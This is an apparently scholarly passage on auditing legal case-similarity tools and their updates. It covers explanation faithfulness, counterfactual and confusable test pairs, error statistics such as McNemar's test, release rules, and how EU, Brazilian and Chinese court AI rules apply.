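Two law graduates checked ChatGLM's labels for 100 cases and found 97% of the charges and 82% of the elements correct. If errors occur independently, all five elements of a case are correct only about 37% of the time (0.82⁵). That error rate is acceptable for a ranking that gives elements little weight, but not for a court applying the a fortiori rule to the labels. The check also seems to have covered only the elements that ChatGLM listed, not those it missed.

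### Explanations written by language models

The easiest way to obtain a legal explanation is to give a language model the two cases and ask why they are similar. The answer may be plausible, meaning that a lawyer finds it convincing, without being faithful to how the encoder produced the similarity score. The language model has no access to the encoder's calculations, and any two judgments under the same charge have enough in common for it to write a fluent explanation. It might write about the limits of self-defence when the score depended on the description of a bar.

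IOT-Match shows how easily such text can support a wrong answer. For every pair of cases, its language models generate explanations for three grades, at most one of which is correct. The system outputs only the explanation for the chosen grade. It would be more useful to also give the judge the reasons against the match, as an opposing lawyer would in HYPO.

IOT-Match uses the text of its explanations to calculate the score, and ReaKase-8B does the same with generated legal reasoning, so the text partly determines the score. But the model may still respond to something other than the reasons stated. Yu and colleagues noted that explanations for the same grade tend to have the same form, so the classifier could infer the grade from the form alone. They added a training penalty to discourage this.

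How much faithfulness matters depends on who uses the explanation. Bex and Prakken want judges to consider only the content of a justification. On that view, a sound legal comparison is useful even if the tool matched the cases for another reason. The judge can check the comparison against the two judgments. But someone deciding whether the court should keep using the tool needs to know what produced the score. If the tool matched two cases because of their setting but presents a polished paragraph about self-defence, the fault stays hidden, and the tool will keep leaving out cases with the same defence in other settings.

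Lawyers should judge whether an explanation is legally sound. Bex and Prakken call for legal experts to rate explanations, as doctors once rated the advice of the medical program MYCIN, and for experiments on whether explanations improve judges' decisions. They point out that Dutch researchers ran such studies in the late 1980s and 1990s with civil servants who decided on social benefits, but that these have since become rare.

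The human evaluation of IOT-Match was much narrower. Two annotators judged whether its explanations had the same meaning as the experts' explanations, and they accepted 46 of 50 on ELAM. At its overall accuracy, the model would give about 13 of 50 pairs the wrong grade. The sample may have been unusually easy, the annotators may have seen explanations written for the correct grade instead of the one the model chose, or they may have accepted some explanations that supported a wrong grade.

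## Auditing a similarity tool and its updates

Reading a few explanations can reveal that a tool matched two cases for a bad reason, but not how often this happens. To find out, an auditor runs the tool on many pairs of cases for which lawyers have already decided the right output. The audit has six steps:

1. Write the legal criteria of similarity as statements that a test can contradict.
2. Have several experts label pairs of cases independently.
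3. Add difficult pairs, on which a tool that relies on superficial resemblance will probably fail.
4. Run the tool with the settings the court uses.
5. Sort the errors by type of case and group of litigant.
6. Repeat all this on every new version before the court adopts it.

Most research on such tests concerns outcome prediction, contract clauses or language models, so it is more useful for deciding how to run an audit than for predicting how well courts' tools would do in one.

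### Testable statements and labels

"The cases must share the disputed point" is not yet a test, because it does not specify what the tool should do. A testable statement describes the cases, the output and the result that counts as a failure:

| Legal criterion | Test cases | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Theme 1457 covers disputes about the date from which the SELIC rate applies | Appeals about similar debts, half of which dispute the date | The tool includes an appeal that does not dispute the date, or leaves out one that does |
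| China's Article 1, if the court reads it with "and" | Two loans with the same facts, one defended as a gift and the other as out of time | The score is above the threshold |
| Chinese guiding cases come first | A guiding case and a local judgment on the same issue | The local judgment ranks higher |

Each statement should cite its legal source and the date from which it applies. When the law changes, the auditor can see which statements and labels to revise.

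The experts should label the pairs without seeing the tool's scores or each other's answers, and give a reason for each label. If the reasons show that they read the criteria differently, the court has to decide which reading applies and the experts have to label those pairs again. If they read the criteria the same way but still label a pair differently, the pair is contested. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models on court tasks, had three attorneys review every label and dropped the items on which they could not reach consensus. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but removes cases on which a judge may most need help. An audit can report contested pairs separately, without counting either output from the tool as an error.

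The auditor also needs a random sample of ordinary pairs from the court's own files. Suppose a tool fails on 1% of ordinary pairs and 20% of difficult ones, and one pair in ten is difficult. Its error rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If half the pairs in a test set were difficult, the error rate on that set would be 10.5%.

### Changing one decisive fact

To make one kind of difficult pair, the auditor copies a case and changes a single fact on which the legal result depends. In the loan example, where a written acknowledgment of the debt saved a late claim, the altered copy leaves out the acknowledgment. An earlier case with an acknowledgment should then match the copy less well than it matches the original.

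The test should require the score to cross the tool's threshold, or require an earlier case without an acknowledgment to move ahead in the ranking. A small change in the right direction is not enough. With 50 equally weighted facts, as before, the cosine would fall only from 1.00 to 0.96, and a tool with a threshold of 0.80 would still report a match.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of this type from Chinese criminal cases, covering 261 charges, to test models that predict whether the facts establish a charge. They removed phrases that gave away the outcome, chose one condition to alter and had a language model write the new version. The altered condition concerned the elements of the offence, its unlawfulness or the defendant's culpability. The pairs then went through automated checks, and annotators trained in criminal law inspected a sample. All versions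 of one source case went into the same part of the data, so no model was tested on a near-copy of a text it had trained on.

They count a correction as safe only if the model gets both versions right. Otherwise, a model could seem to improve by finding fewer charges established. For comparison, they lowered every score by the same amount, enough to fix as many false findings of guilt as their own method did. This made 17.5% of one model's previously correct findings of guilt wrong, compared with 8.5% under their method. The equivalent for a similarity tool is raising the threshold, which removes false matches on the altered copies but also some genuine matches.

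A developer can also train a model to pass the test. Wang and colleagues gave models ordinary training on both versions of each pair, and the models scored nearly 99% on new pairs built the same way. They then tested the trained models on other cases, from which they had removed either the decisive evidence or everything except the accusation. The models still found the charge established 94% to 97% of the time. The auditor should therefore keep some pairs secret from the developer and build them in more than one way.

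Karim (2026), in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, found a similar weakness in contract clauses. This preprint comes from a company with a commercial product in the field, so its results need independent confirmation. Karim paired each of 299 clauses with a correct paraphrase and a near-copy that changed the meaning, for example by replacing "must" with "must not". A ready-made encoder, E5, put the near-copy in the top ten results for 81% of the clauses, but the paraphrase for only 67%. Further training kept every near-copy out of the top ten, but only for the clauses used in that training. When Karim reworded the queries, the share with the paraphrase in the top ten fell from about 99% to 79%.

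Whether returning a near-copy is an error depends on the purpose of the search. Karim notes that someone looking for conflicting clauses wants to find the near-copy. Similarly, a judge may want to read a case without an acknowledgment to see what difference the acknowledgment made, but a tool that groups appeals for common treatment should not group cases that have an acknowledgment with cases that lack one.

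### Changing only names, places or style

The auditor creates another kind of difficult pair by renaming the parties, moving the events to another town or rewriting the text in plainer sentences. The legally relevant facts stay the same, so the score should hardly change and no match should appear or disappear. The auditor has to decide beforehand how much the score may change.

Some of these details matter in certain areas of law. The town may determine which court has jurisdiction, and nationality may be the basis of a refugee claim. The name of a cited precedent also carries legal information. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaces a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", leaves the rest of the text alone and checks whether a language model selects a different legal holding. In that test, an unchanged answer may mean that the model did not use the precedent. In a changed-name test of a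 similarity tool, the auditor should therefore replace the parties' names but leave the cited authorities unchanged.

TriBench-Ko uses pairs in which only a protected attribute, such as gender or nationality, differs. A model passes a pair if it answers both versions correctly. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, passed 80.8% of these pairs, and 85.2% of its individual answers were correct. It therefore got exactly one version right in 8.8% of pairs and neither in 10.4%. Only the 8.8% show the answer changing with the attribute, so an audit should count changed outputs separately from wrong ones.

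Writing style can also put a group of litigants at a disadvantage. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of search in Canadian case law, compared queries in expert legal style with queries in lay language. In the basic configurations, the systems always did better on the expert queries. An auditor can test for this by having someone rewrite a lawyer's statement of facts the way a litigant without a lawyer might write it.

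A single failure can justify a review even when the average failure rate is low. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of a rejected job applicant who would have been hired if he had been white. According to the paper, he can rely on this even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the job. If a match disappears when only a party's ethnicity changes, and the law gives ethnicity no role in the case, the court should likewise investigate the match. The auditor should first repeat the test to rule out random variation.

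### Confusable cases

Altered cases take time to write and may be unrealistic, so an audit also needs real cases that a tool is likely to confuse. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *RLJP*, use what they call confusable cases to test rules for predicting Chinese judgments. These are cases with very similar facts but different legal outcomes. To find them for theft, for example, they would take these steps:

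1. Encode the facts of every theft case and every case with another outcome.
2. Calculate the cosine between each theft case and each of the others.
3. For each theft case, keep the other case with the highest cosine.

An auditor can do the same with the tool's own encoder to find the pairs it is most likely to mix up. But using only these pairs to compare two versions would bias the comparison. Pairs that the old encoder places too close together are among its worst mistakes, so a new version will probably look better on them even if it makes as many mistakes elsewhere. Choosing candidates with both versions, or with an unrelated encoder, reduces this bias.

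The auditor should check pairs with low similarity scores as well as the closest pairs. *CaseFacts* (2026), a test collection of legal claims, took 1,000 pairs from each 0.1-wide band of cosine similarity between 0.2 and 0.9, and all pairs above 0.9. Most of the contradictions it detected between cases had a cosine of about 0.7 or more, so that range is a sensible place to look for false matches. But missed matches, such as two cases that raise the same question in different words, will have low scores.

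A different outcome makes a pair worth checking but does not prove that the cases are legally dissimilar. Zhang and colleagues count the prison term as part of the outcome, so two thefts can be confusable because their sentences differ. Courts also contradict themselves. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) describes how panels of the Czech Constitutional Court ruled differently in 2006 and 2007 on whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects who refuse to cooperate in giving DNA samples. The court settled the question in 2010. A search on that question should return the decisions on both sides.

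If an auditor labelled the Czech decisions as dissimilar because their outcomes differed, the tool would score lower for finding the inconsistency that comparing cases should reveal. Lawyers therefore have to label confusable cases by the legal criteria, preferably without seeing the outcomes.

### No failures in 300 pairs

Suppose the tool makes no mistakes on 300 pairs. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent pairs is (1 - p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

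p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If an auditor tests about 300 pairs and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs tested. At a rate of 1%, a court that matches 50,000 appeals could still get 500 wrong matches.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are a random and independent sample of the kind of pair the claim is about. If the auditor made 300 pairs by altering 30 source cases ten times each, and the ten versions of a case always pass or fail together, there are only 30 independent observations and the upper bound is 9.5%.

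Duplicates cause a similar problem. In an early version of Karim's legal test set, 22% of the entries were duplicates, which raised the share of correct paraphrases in the top ten by 16 percentage points. Karim also declines to state an upper bound on the failure rate from the 299 clauses that produced no failures, because those clauses were used in training. Repeating the test with larger archives did not increase the sample size, since the clauses stayed the same.

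### Precedent retrieval in TriBench-Ko

TriBench-Ko tests whether a language model can recognise the relevant precedents among cases that a search has already found. The model receives the facts of a case and a proposed selection of precedents, and must judge whether the selection is right, answering yes or no. Precedent retrieval was the hardest of the four tasks for the 13 models tested, with a mean F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.699 for summarising judgments.

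The models did worst on the test of omitted precedents, with a mean F1 of 0.293 and an accuracy of 33.2%. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have scored 76.0%. A judge who asked such a model whether a list of precedents was complete could get false reassurance.

These figures are a rough guide at best. The questions on omitted precedents came from only ten source items. Some models also tended to answer yes regardless of the question. One did so for every question in the benchmark and another for 97% of them. The average includes many small models, but GPT-5.4 reached 78.2% on precedent retrieval as a whole, and newer models may do better. TriBench-Ko did not test encoders that search an archive.

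An audit of a search tool must also test for omissions, which can't be found by checking only the cases the tool returned. Lawyers can search for relevant cases by other means, such as keywords and citations, and see which ones the tool missed. They should also read a random sample of low-ranked cases, because the tool and the other searches may all have missed the same relevant cases.

### Errors by type of case and group of litigant

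*CanLegalRAGBench* includes an example that suggests how to categorise errors. Someone asked whether an ex-partner who kept entering their home, even after the police had been involved, would face a real penalty. The search returned cases on a similar topic that differed in the legal issue, the roles of the parties or the stage of the proceedings. A developer needs to separate these errors because each type may need a different correction.

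Results for small groups can be almost worthless. *Cassette* (2026) concludes that its search model is robust across types of Canadian case. Its test set had 220 queries about courts, procedure and administrative law and 87 about crime and public safety, but only five about immigration and one about finance. On the five immigration queries, the model scored 31.5 out of 100, against 51.4 for an earlier model. Five queries are too few to show either that the model is worse on immigration cases or that it is robust on them. Even five tests with no failures would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 45%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate for immigration cases is below 1%, a court needs about 300 independent immigration pairs with no failures.

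Looking at the outcomes of past cases instead of expert labels makes the analysis harder. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*, applied three common machine-learning methods to 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions. They compared grant rates by recorded features, grouped the decisions by their embeddings, and trained models to predict the outcome. The methods disagreed about where disparities existed:

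| Possible source of disparity | Grant rates | Groups of embeddings | Outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | yes | no | yes |
| City | yes | no | no |
| Claimant's characteristics | yes | country only | no |
| Judge | yes | yes | no |

The groups of embeddings most closely resemble a similarity tool. One group contained 89.3% of all the decisions that granted protection, but the groups reflected the language of the decisions more than their legal reasons. Decisions in one group used more words about credibility, a common reason for rejection, while those in the other mentioned family ties and vulnerability more often. Two prediction models also differed on gender. One correctly identified more of the successful claims by men (86.1%) than by women (80.8%), while the other identified slightly more of those by women (99.8%) than by men (97.8%).

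Barale and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can distinguish an unjust disparity from a lawful one. Nationality and political opinion can be legal grounds for protection, so different grant rates may be justified, and a disparity alone doesn't show unfairness. The methods also disagree with each other, but this is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because they measure different things. For instance, a judge's identity may add little to a prediction that already uses the date and city.

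An auditor of a similarity tool can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing error rates instead of outcomes. If the tool misses a larger share of expert-identified matches among women's refugee claims than among men's, it is less useful to women, whatever the right grant rate is. This comparison works only if the experts' labels are equally reliable for both groups.

### Comparing two versions

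In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, an update produced 60 negative flips and 70 gains, so accuracy rose by one percentage point. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs on which one version is right and the other wrong, because the rest do not show which version is better:

(gains - flips)² / (gains + flips) = (70 - 60)² / 130 = 100/130 = 0.77

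The p-value is about 0.38, meaning that if the two versions were equally accurate in general, a difference at least this large would occur in about 38% of samples. The improvement may therefore be due to chance, although 130 judgements did change. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse to 3.2 points better.

With 130 changes, the p-value would fall below the usual 0.05 only if at least 77 were gains and the rest flips. The auditor would need about 5,000 pairs to confirm a one-point gain with the same proportions of gains and flips.

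A small overall change in accuracy can hide a large one for a particular group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs involve litigants without a lawyer, and the update changes 20 of these from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 15 points for this group and rises by 2.8 points for everyone else. McNemar's statistic for the group is 15²/25 = 9, with a p-value of 0.0027. But if the auditor checked 20 groups to find this one, at least one low p-value was more likely to occur by chance. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 20, and the result narrowly misses the new threshold of 0.0025. The auditor should then test this group again on new pairs.

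McNemar's test needs right-or-wrong answers, so it does not suit measures of ranking quality. For these, the auditor can use bootstrapping, as Wang and colleagues did for their own measures. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the test pairs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original result is. If several pairs come from one source case, the program should draw source cases instead of pairs.

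When files are unlabelled and people read only the changed judgements, the auditor has to decide how many to have them read. Suppose an update changes the judgements on 13,000 of 100,000 pairs. A random sample of about 400 changes is enough to estimate the share that are worse to within five percentage points. Rare but serious mistakes need a separate search, since a sample of 400 will probably miss a fault that affects 10 of the 13,000.

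### Records for later review

A litigant may challenge a match months after the court made it, when the tool has already changed. To reconstruct what happened, the court needs to keep:

- the model version, including the version of any outside model and the text-cleaning steps;
- the index date, which shows whether an earlier case was in the archive at the time;
- the query, in the exact form the tool received, so that a reviewer can see whether it lost any text;
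- the ranked list, with scores and in the order the user saw it;
- the threshold, which shows why the tool reported a match or did not.

For a grouped appeal, the record should also show who confirmed the match. The court has to protect these records as carefully as the case file, because the queries contain facts about the parties.

Keeping the list is safer than relying on running the query again, because the results may differ. TriBench-Ko sent the same questions to each model five times, using the setting that minimises random variation. GPT-5.4 answered 91.2% of items correctly all five times, but 92.1% of its individual answers were correct, so some of its answers must have changed between runs.

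The court can also store a hash of each model and index file, so that it could prove which files it audited. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Karim publishes hashes of the test files, trained models and results so that others can check that they have the same ones.

### Release rules

The simplest release rule is a cap on negative flips. In the example, negative flips affect 6.6% of the pairs that the old version got right, so a cap of 5% would block the update. The cap limits disruption, but a developer can satisfy it by copying the old version's behaviour, including its mistakes. The cap also counts all flips equally, so a court can add a short list of pairs that every version must get right, such as clear examples of each binding precedent or theme.

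Requiring a statistically significant gain in accuracy does not limit disruption. With 5,000 pairs and the same proportions as in the example, an update would lose 300 correct judgements and gain 350. McNemar's statistic would be 2,500/650 = 3.85, just above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, so the update would pass. A court that wants both accuracy and stability needs a separate rule for each.

In a trial run, the new version processes incoming cases alongside the old one, but staff continue to see only the old results. This tests the update on current documents and new legal questions that the labelled pairs may not cover. The trial has to last long enough to catch rare faults. If a fault affects one appeal in 1,000, a trial with 300 appeals has a 74% chance of missing it, while one with 3,000 has a 5% chance. Because staff do not see the new suggestions, the trial also does not show how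 they would react to them.

The court should be able to return to the old version if a serious fault appears after release, so it has to keep the old model, threshold and cleaning steps, and continue adding new judgments to the old index. Going back does not undo the matches the new version has already made, so staff have to use the records to find the affected appeals and check them again. If the law has changed since the old version was trained, going back also restores outdated similarity judgements. For some themes, it may then be safer to turn off automatic matching and have people match appeals by hand.

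### Access and independence

An auditor can do much of this without seeing inside the model. To test altered cases, the auditor only needs to submit a text and see the score or ranking. If the tool shows only a ranked list, the auditor can still check whether the right case moves up or down, but not how close a score is to the threshold.

Without access to the training data and the model's internals, the auditor usually cannot find out whether the test pairs were in the training data, or trace a score back through the model. Using test pairs that the developer has never seen reduces the risk of overlap with the training data. If an outside supplier hosts the model, the auditor should also resubmit some of the first pairs at the end, in case the supplier changed the model during the audit.

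Dou and Dou (2025) point out in *Towards Just AI* that the data and parameters of judicial AI systems are often proprietary, which hides possible discrimination from the people affected. A litigant who suspects unequal treatment also has trouble finding comparable cases with different outcomes. A court can improve access by requiring a test connection, notice of every update and permission to publish test results in its contract with the supplier. The court can also give an auditor confidential access to a model that the supplier will not disclose to the public.

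Dou and Dou also warn against relying only on designers to judge whether an algorithm discriminates or needs correction. A developer knows the system best but has an interest in passing the audit, and may have chosen the test pairs while building the system. The court is not fully independent either if it chose the tool and would have to explain a failure. An outside auditor should choose the secret pairs, appoint the experts who label them and be able to report bad results without losing payment.

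Someone other than the developer should also set the pass mark, before anyone runs the test. Karim preregistered a criterion for how the trained models should behave on clauses from other fields. One of twelve results missed it, at 0.2957 when the minimum was 0.30. Karim reports the miss but no longer treats the criterion as a condition for the method's validity. That may be reasonable, since the criterion oddly required the method to work badly outside its own field. But if a supplier could drop a court's criterion after missing it, the court would have no reliable basis for refusing an update.

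## What laws and court rules require

Whether a court must audit a similarity tool or explain its matches depends on where the court sits, and often on how the law classifies the tool. The European Union, Brazil and China all have rules on AI in the courts, but they differ on how risky such a tool is. A program that suggests precedents to a judge will probably count as high-risk in the EU but is normally classed as low-risk in Brazil. China's top court encourages the development of such programs.

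### The EU AI Act and its exemptions

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, places most of its duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it, so a court that builds and uses its own tool is both. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts of a case.

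The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the start for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the same date.

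Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if its purpose is only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability.

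The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain examples for courts. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and there is no formal timetable for adopting them. They are still the best available indication of how authorities will read the exemptions. Under the draft, the purpose the provider gives a system determines whether it falls under Annex III, even if a person checks the output.

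### A recommender, a grouping tool and a warning

A tool that reads the facts of a pending case and suggests precedents will probably be high-risk, because the European Commission gives this as an example of help with researching and interpreting the law. If the tool also suggests how the precedents apply, the Commission rules out every exemption. The exemption for preparatory work is doubtful even for a tool that only lists cases. The Act's examples of such work include searching, but the draft limits the exemption to general background information and excludes specific recommendations for the case. A list chosen from the facts of the case looks more like a recommendation.

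Searching by keyword or area of law is outside point 8(a). The Commission would also exempt a public case-law database that people can search in ordinary language. This distinction is hard to apply to an encoder. A judge might search for "tenant evicted for unpaid rent" and then paste in three pages of facts from the file. The encoder handles both texts in the same way, but the first search resembles the exempt database and the second resembles the high-risk recommender. Two providers could therefore sell the same model under different classifications by describing its purpose differently. The draft also seems inconsistent about ranking. Systems that score or rank the data for an assessment do not qualify for the procedural exemption, but an ordinary-language search normally ranks its results.

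A tool that only groups appeals is more likely to be exempt than one that does more. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that groups claims with recurring facts, finds similar past decisions, and prepares text for the new decision. Grouping alone could count as preparatory, but the Commission assesses the three functions together, so the system is high-risk.

EU law does not apply to Brazil's tools, but they show why classification can be difficult. Athos forms groups for staff to study, which resembles the first function. VICTOR matches an appeal to a defined legal question, which is harder to classify. The draft exempts sorting claims into types such as contract or inheritance, but not recommending whether a case is admissible, even if staff review the recommendation. Such a match can suspend an appeal and determine which ruling will decide it, so it seems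 closer to the admissibility example.

A deviation warning can qualify for the exemption only if the human assessment is already complete, so a tool that shows the usual sentence before the judge has chosen one does not qualify. It is less clear whether a finished but unsigned draft judgment counts as complete. It may, because the draft guidelines treat a different tool, which checks draft judgments for missed factual questions, as improving completed work.

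The exemption also depends on what the warning contains. In the earlier sentencing example, showing the judge that similar cases cluster around eight months could be exempt, but proposing a sentence of eight months could not, because the Commission does not allow an exempt tool to derive criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment. The tool must also give the judge enough information about the discrepancy to review it properly. A bare alert would not be enough, and the judge would probably need to see the comparison cases.

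Some of these tools could lose the exemption if they profile people. A sentencing tool that compares defendants by their past behaviour might evaluate their personal characteristics, but a tool that groups appeals by legal question does not. A court could also lose the exemption by using deviation warnings to appraise its judges. In the Commission's recruitment example, a system that evaluates the interviewers while looking for unusual decisions is profiling them.

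The provider decides whether an exemption applies and must document the reasons before the tool goes into use. It must also register the tool in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified registration in 2026 but kept it because they regard it as crucial for supervision and public accountability. National authorities can request the documented assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid its duties.

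### What a high-risk tool must do

Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties that bear most directly on a similarity tool:

- Transparency (Article 13): the court must be able to interpret the output. The provider supplies instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), disregard an output and stop the system.
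- Accuracy (Article 15): the tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider declares the level and how it measured it.

None of these articles prescribes a specific form of explanation. A provider could highlight passages that contributed to a score, list shared factors, or only describe carefully how the tool works. Providers of point 8(a) systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body, so the independent audit described in the previous section goes beyond what the Act requires before release.

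Article 15 also does not define what counts as a right answer. A provider that trained a recommender on citations could declare how often the tool finds the cases that judges cited, and the figure could be correct even if many of those cases are not similar in law. Article 10, on training and test data, requires the provider to set out its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A provider that uses citations would have to state that it treats cited cases as similar. A court could then see the assumption and object to it, but the Act does not require the assumption to match the law on similar cases.

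The Omnibus made it easier to compare an AI system's error rates between ethnic groups. This comparison requires data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, under the same safeguards. A court can therefore use this permission to test a tool it did not build, or one exempt from the high-risk duties.

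Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A litigant might learn that a tool suggested an earlier judgment and that the judge followed it, but not why the tool ranked that judgment first.

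Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and an exempt system does not count as high-risk. A litigant whose appeal is delayed because an exempt tool put it in the wrong group therefore probably can't use this right, though such litigants seem to be among those who need it most. Because it depends on the high-risk classification, the right is also unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

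### Retraining as a substantial modification

The AI Act deals with retraining mainly through its rules on substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new assessment, and whoever makes it takes on the duties of a provider. A court that substantially modifies a purchased tool therefore becomes responsible for the tool's compliance.

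Ordinary retraining may not reach this level. The update in the example of 1,000 pairs changed 130 judgements, but accuracy stayed above 90%. If the provider had declared 90% accuracy, it could argue that the tool still complies. It could also have described regular retraining in its original assessment, which would make the change a planned one. It is unclear whether the requirement to perform consistently covers such changes, because a tool can keep the same accuracy while changing its answers on particular pairs. Articles 13 to 15 set no limit on negative flips.

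Article 15 requires the provider of a system that continues to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. This can happen when judges cite the cases a tool ranks highly and the tool then learns from those citations. A provider that retrains its tool once a year might argue that the tool does not "continue to learn" between versions, although retraining creates the same loop.

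Retraining can also affect whether tools that predate the high-risk duties must comply with them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these tools had to comply only after a significant change to their design, though tools for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. Retraining the same model on new data is probably not a design change, but switching to a new base model might be.

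### Brazil's Resolution 615

The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, adopted *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution is in force and binds all courts except the Supreme Court (STF), which is outside the Council's authority. It therefore applies to Athos, at the STJ, but not to VICTOR, at the STF.

Each court that develops or buys a tool assesses the tool's risk, preferably during testing, and a national committee can change the classification. The CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists high-risk uses, which include identifying people's behaviour patterns, assessing evidence in disputes, and drawing conclusions about how a rule or precedent applies to particular facts. Grouping cases, finding relevant precedents and detecting departures from earlier decisions are low-risk,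 provided that the tool does not replace human assessment.

All three kinds of similarity tool therefore normally fall in the low-risk class. The theme match is again the doubtful case, because a tool that reports that an appeal raises the question in Theme 1457 could be grouping the appeal or concluding that a precedent governs it. The article on risk classes requires regular audits and continuous monitoring only for high-risk tools. But the resolution also contains general duties to audit and monitor AI tools, including low-risk ones, for compatibility with fundamental rights, in proportion to their impact.

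The resolution addresses retraining much more directly than the EU Act. It includes retraining in its definition of a system's life cycle and requires courts to check compatibility with fundamental rights at every stage, expressly including updates and any retraining, with no exception for small or planned changes. The check covers fundamental rights, not the accuracy of each match. An update that randomly moves appeals out of their proper theme could therefore pass if it does not disadvantage any particular group, although a strict reading of equality before the law might make it fail.

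The resolution's rules on explanation are weaker. It defines explainability as a clear understanding, whenever technically possible, of how the AI reaches its "decisions". A court could argue that this is impossible for an old model such as Doc2Vec, and the resolution does not require choosing a model that is easier to explain. An audit does not need unrestricted access to the source code if there are other ways to control the use of data and the automated decisions.

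The CNJ bans tools whose results no one can review or change. It also calls for human supervision at every stage of development and use, with an exception for auxiliary tools that support decisions, as similarity tools do. Another provision requires supervision suited to the risk, so the exception probably lets people supervise these tools less closely but doesn't remove the need for supervision.

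If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar association, public prosecutors and other authorised bodies can see its impact assessment and ask the national committee to consider an audit. Individual litigants are not among them, although the resolution recognises as a general principle that AI results can be challenged (contestability). A court that finds discriminatory bias must correct or suspend the tool. If it can't remove the bias, it must stop using the tool and cancel its registration on Sinapses, the judiciary's platform for storing, testing and auditing AI models.

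Compliance with principles like these can be weak evidence that the matches are good. Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas (2025), in *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV*, compared VICTOR with the CNJ's earlier resolution of 2020 and with a European ethical charter, and concluded that it was in line with both. They worked from published descriptions and did not test the tool. The 93% accuracy they report is for sorting documents by type, such as judgments and appeals, not for matching appeals to themes. They also note that the court's president makes the final decision, but that the project aimed to replace the staff who read the appeals beforehand. The president could keep formal control while fewer people check the matches.

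### China's 2022 opinions

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the judicial field. The opinions guide courts at all levels, but they are judicial policy and do not give litigants a separate right to challenge a tool. They cover similarity tools, since the uses they encourage include suggesting similar cases and warning of deviating judgments.

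Under the opinions, AI may assist judges but not decide cases in their place. Its results are for reference only, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users may decline the tool's help or stop using it at any time. The opinions also call for systems free of discrimination. Data handling and reasoning should be explainable and testable, and responsible bodies should be able to review, assess and keep them on file. Suppliers should describe a product's functions and limits in terms that users can understand. These are general principles, and the opinions set no separate procedure for approving a retrained model.

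The 2024 procedures for the People's Court Case Database regulate the judge's search but not the tool's accuracy. China's interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require providers to ensure that generated content is accurate and reliable, according to *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026). But those measures are aimed at services for the public, so they probably do not cover a tool that only court staff use.

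### International guidance

In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals for judicial bodies and the people who work in them. Their principles include accuracy, explainability, auditability and human oversight. The guidelines are broad enough to include similarity tools, but they do not legally bind any court.

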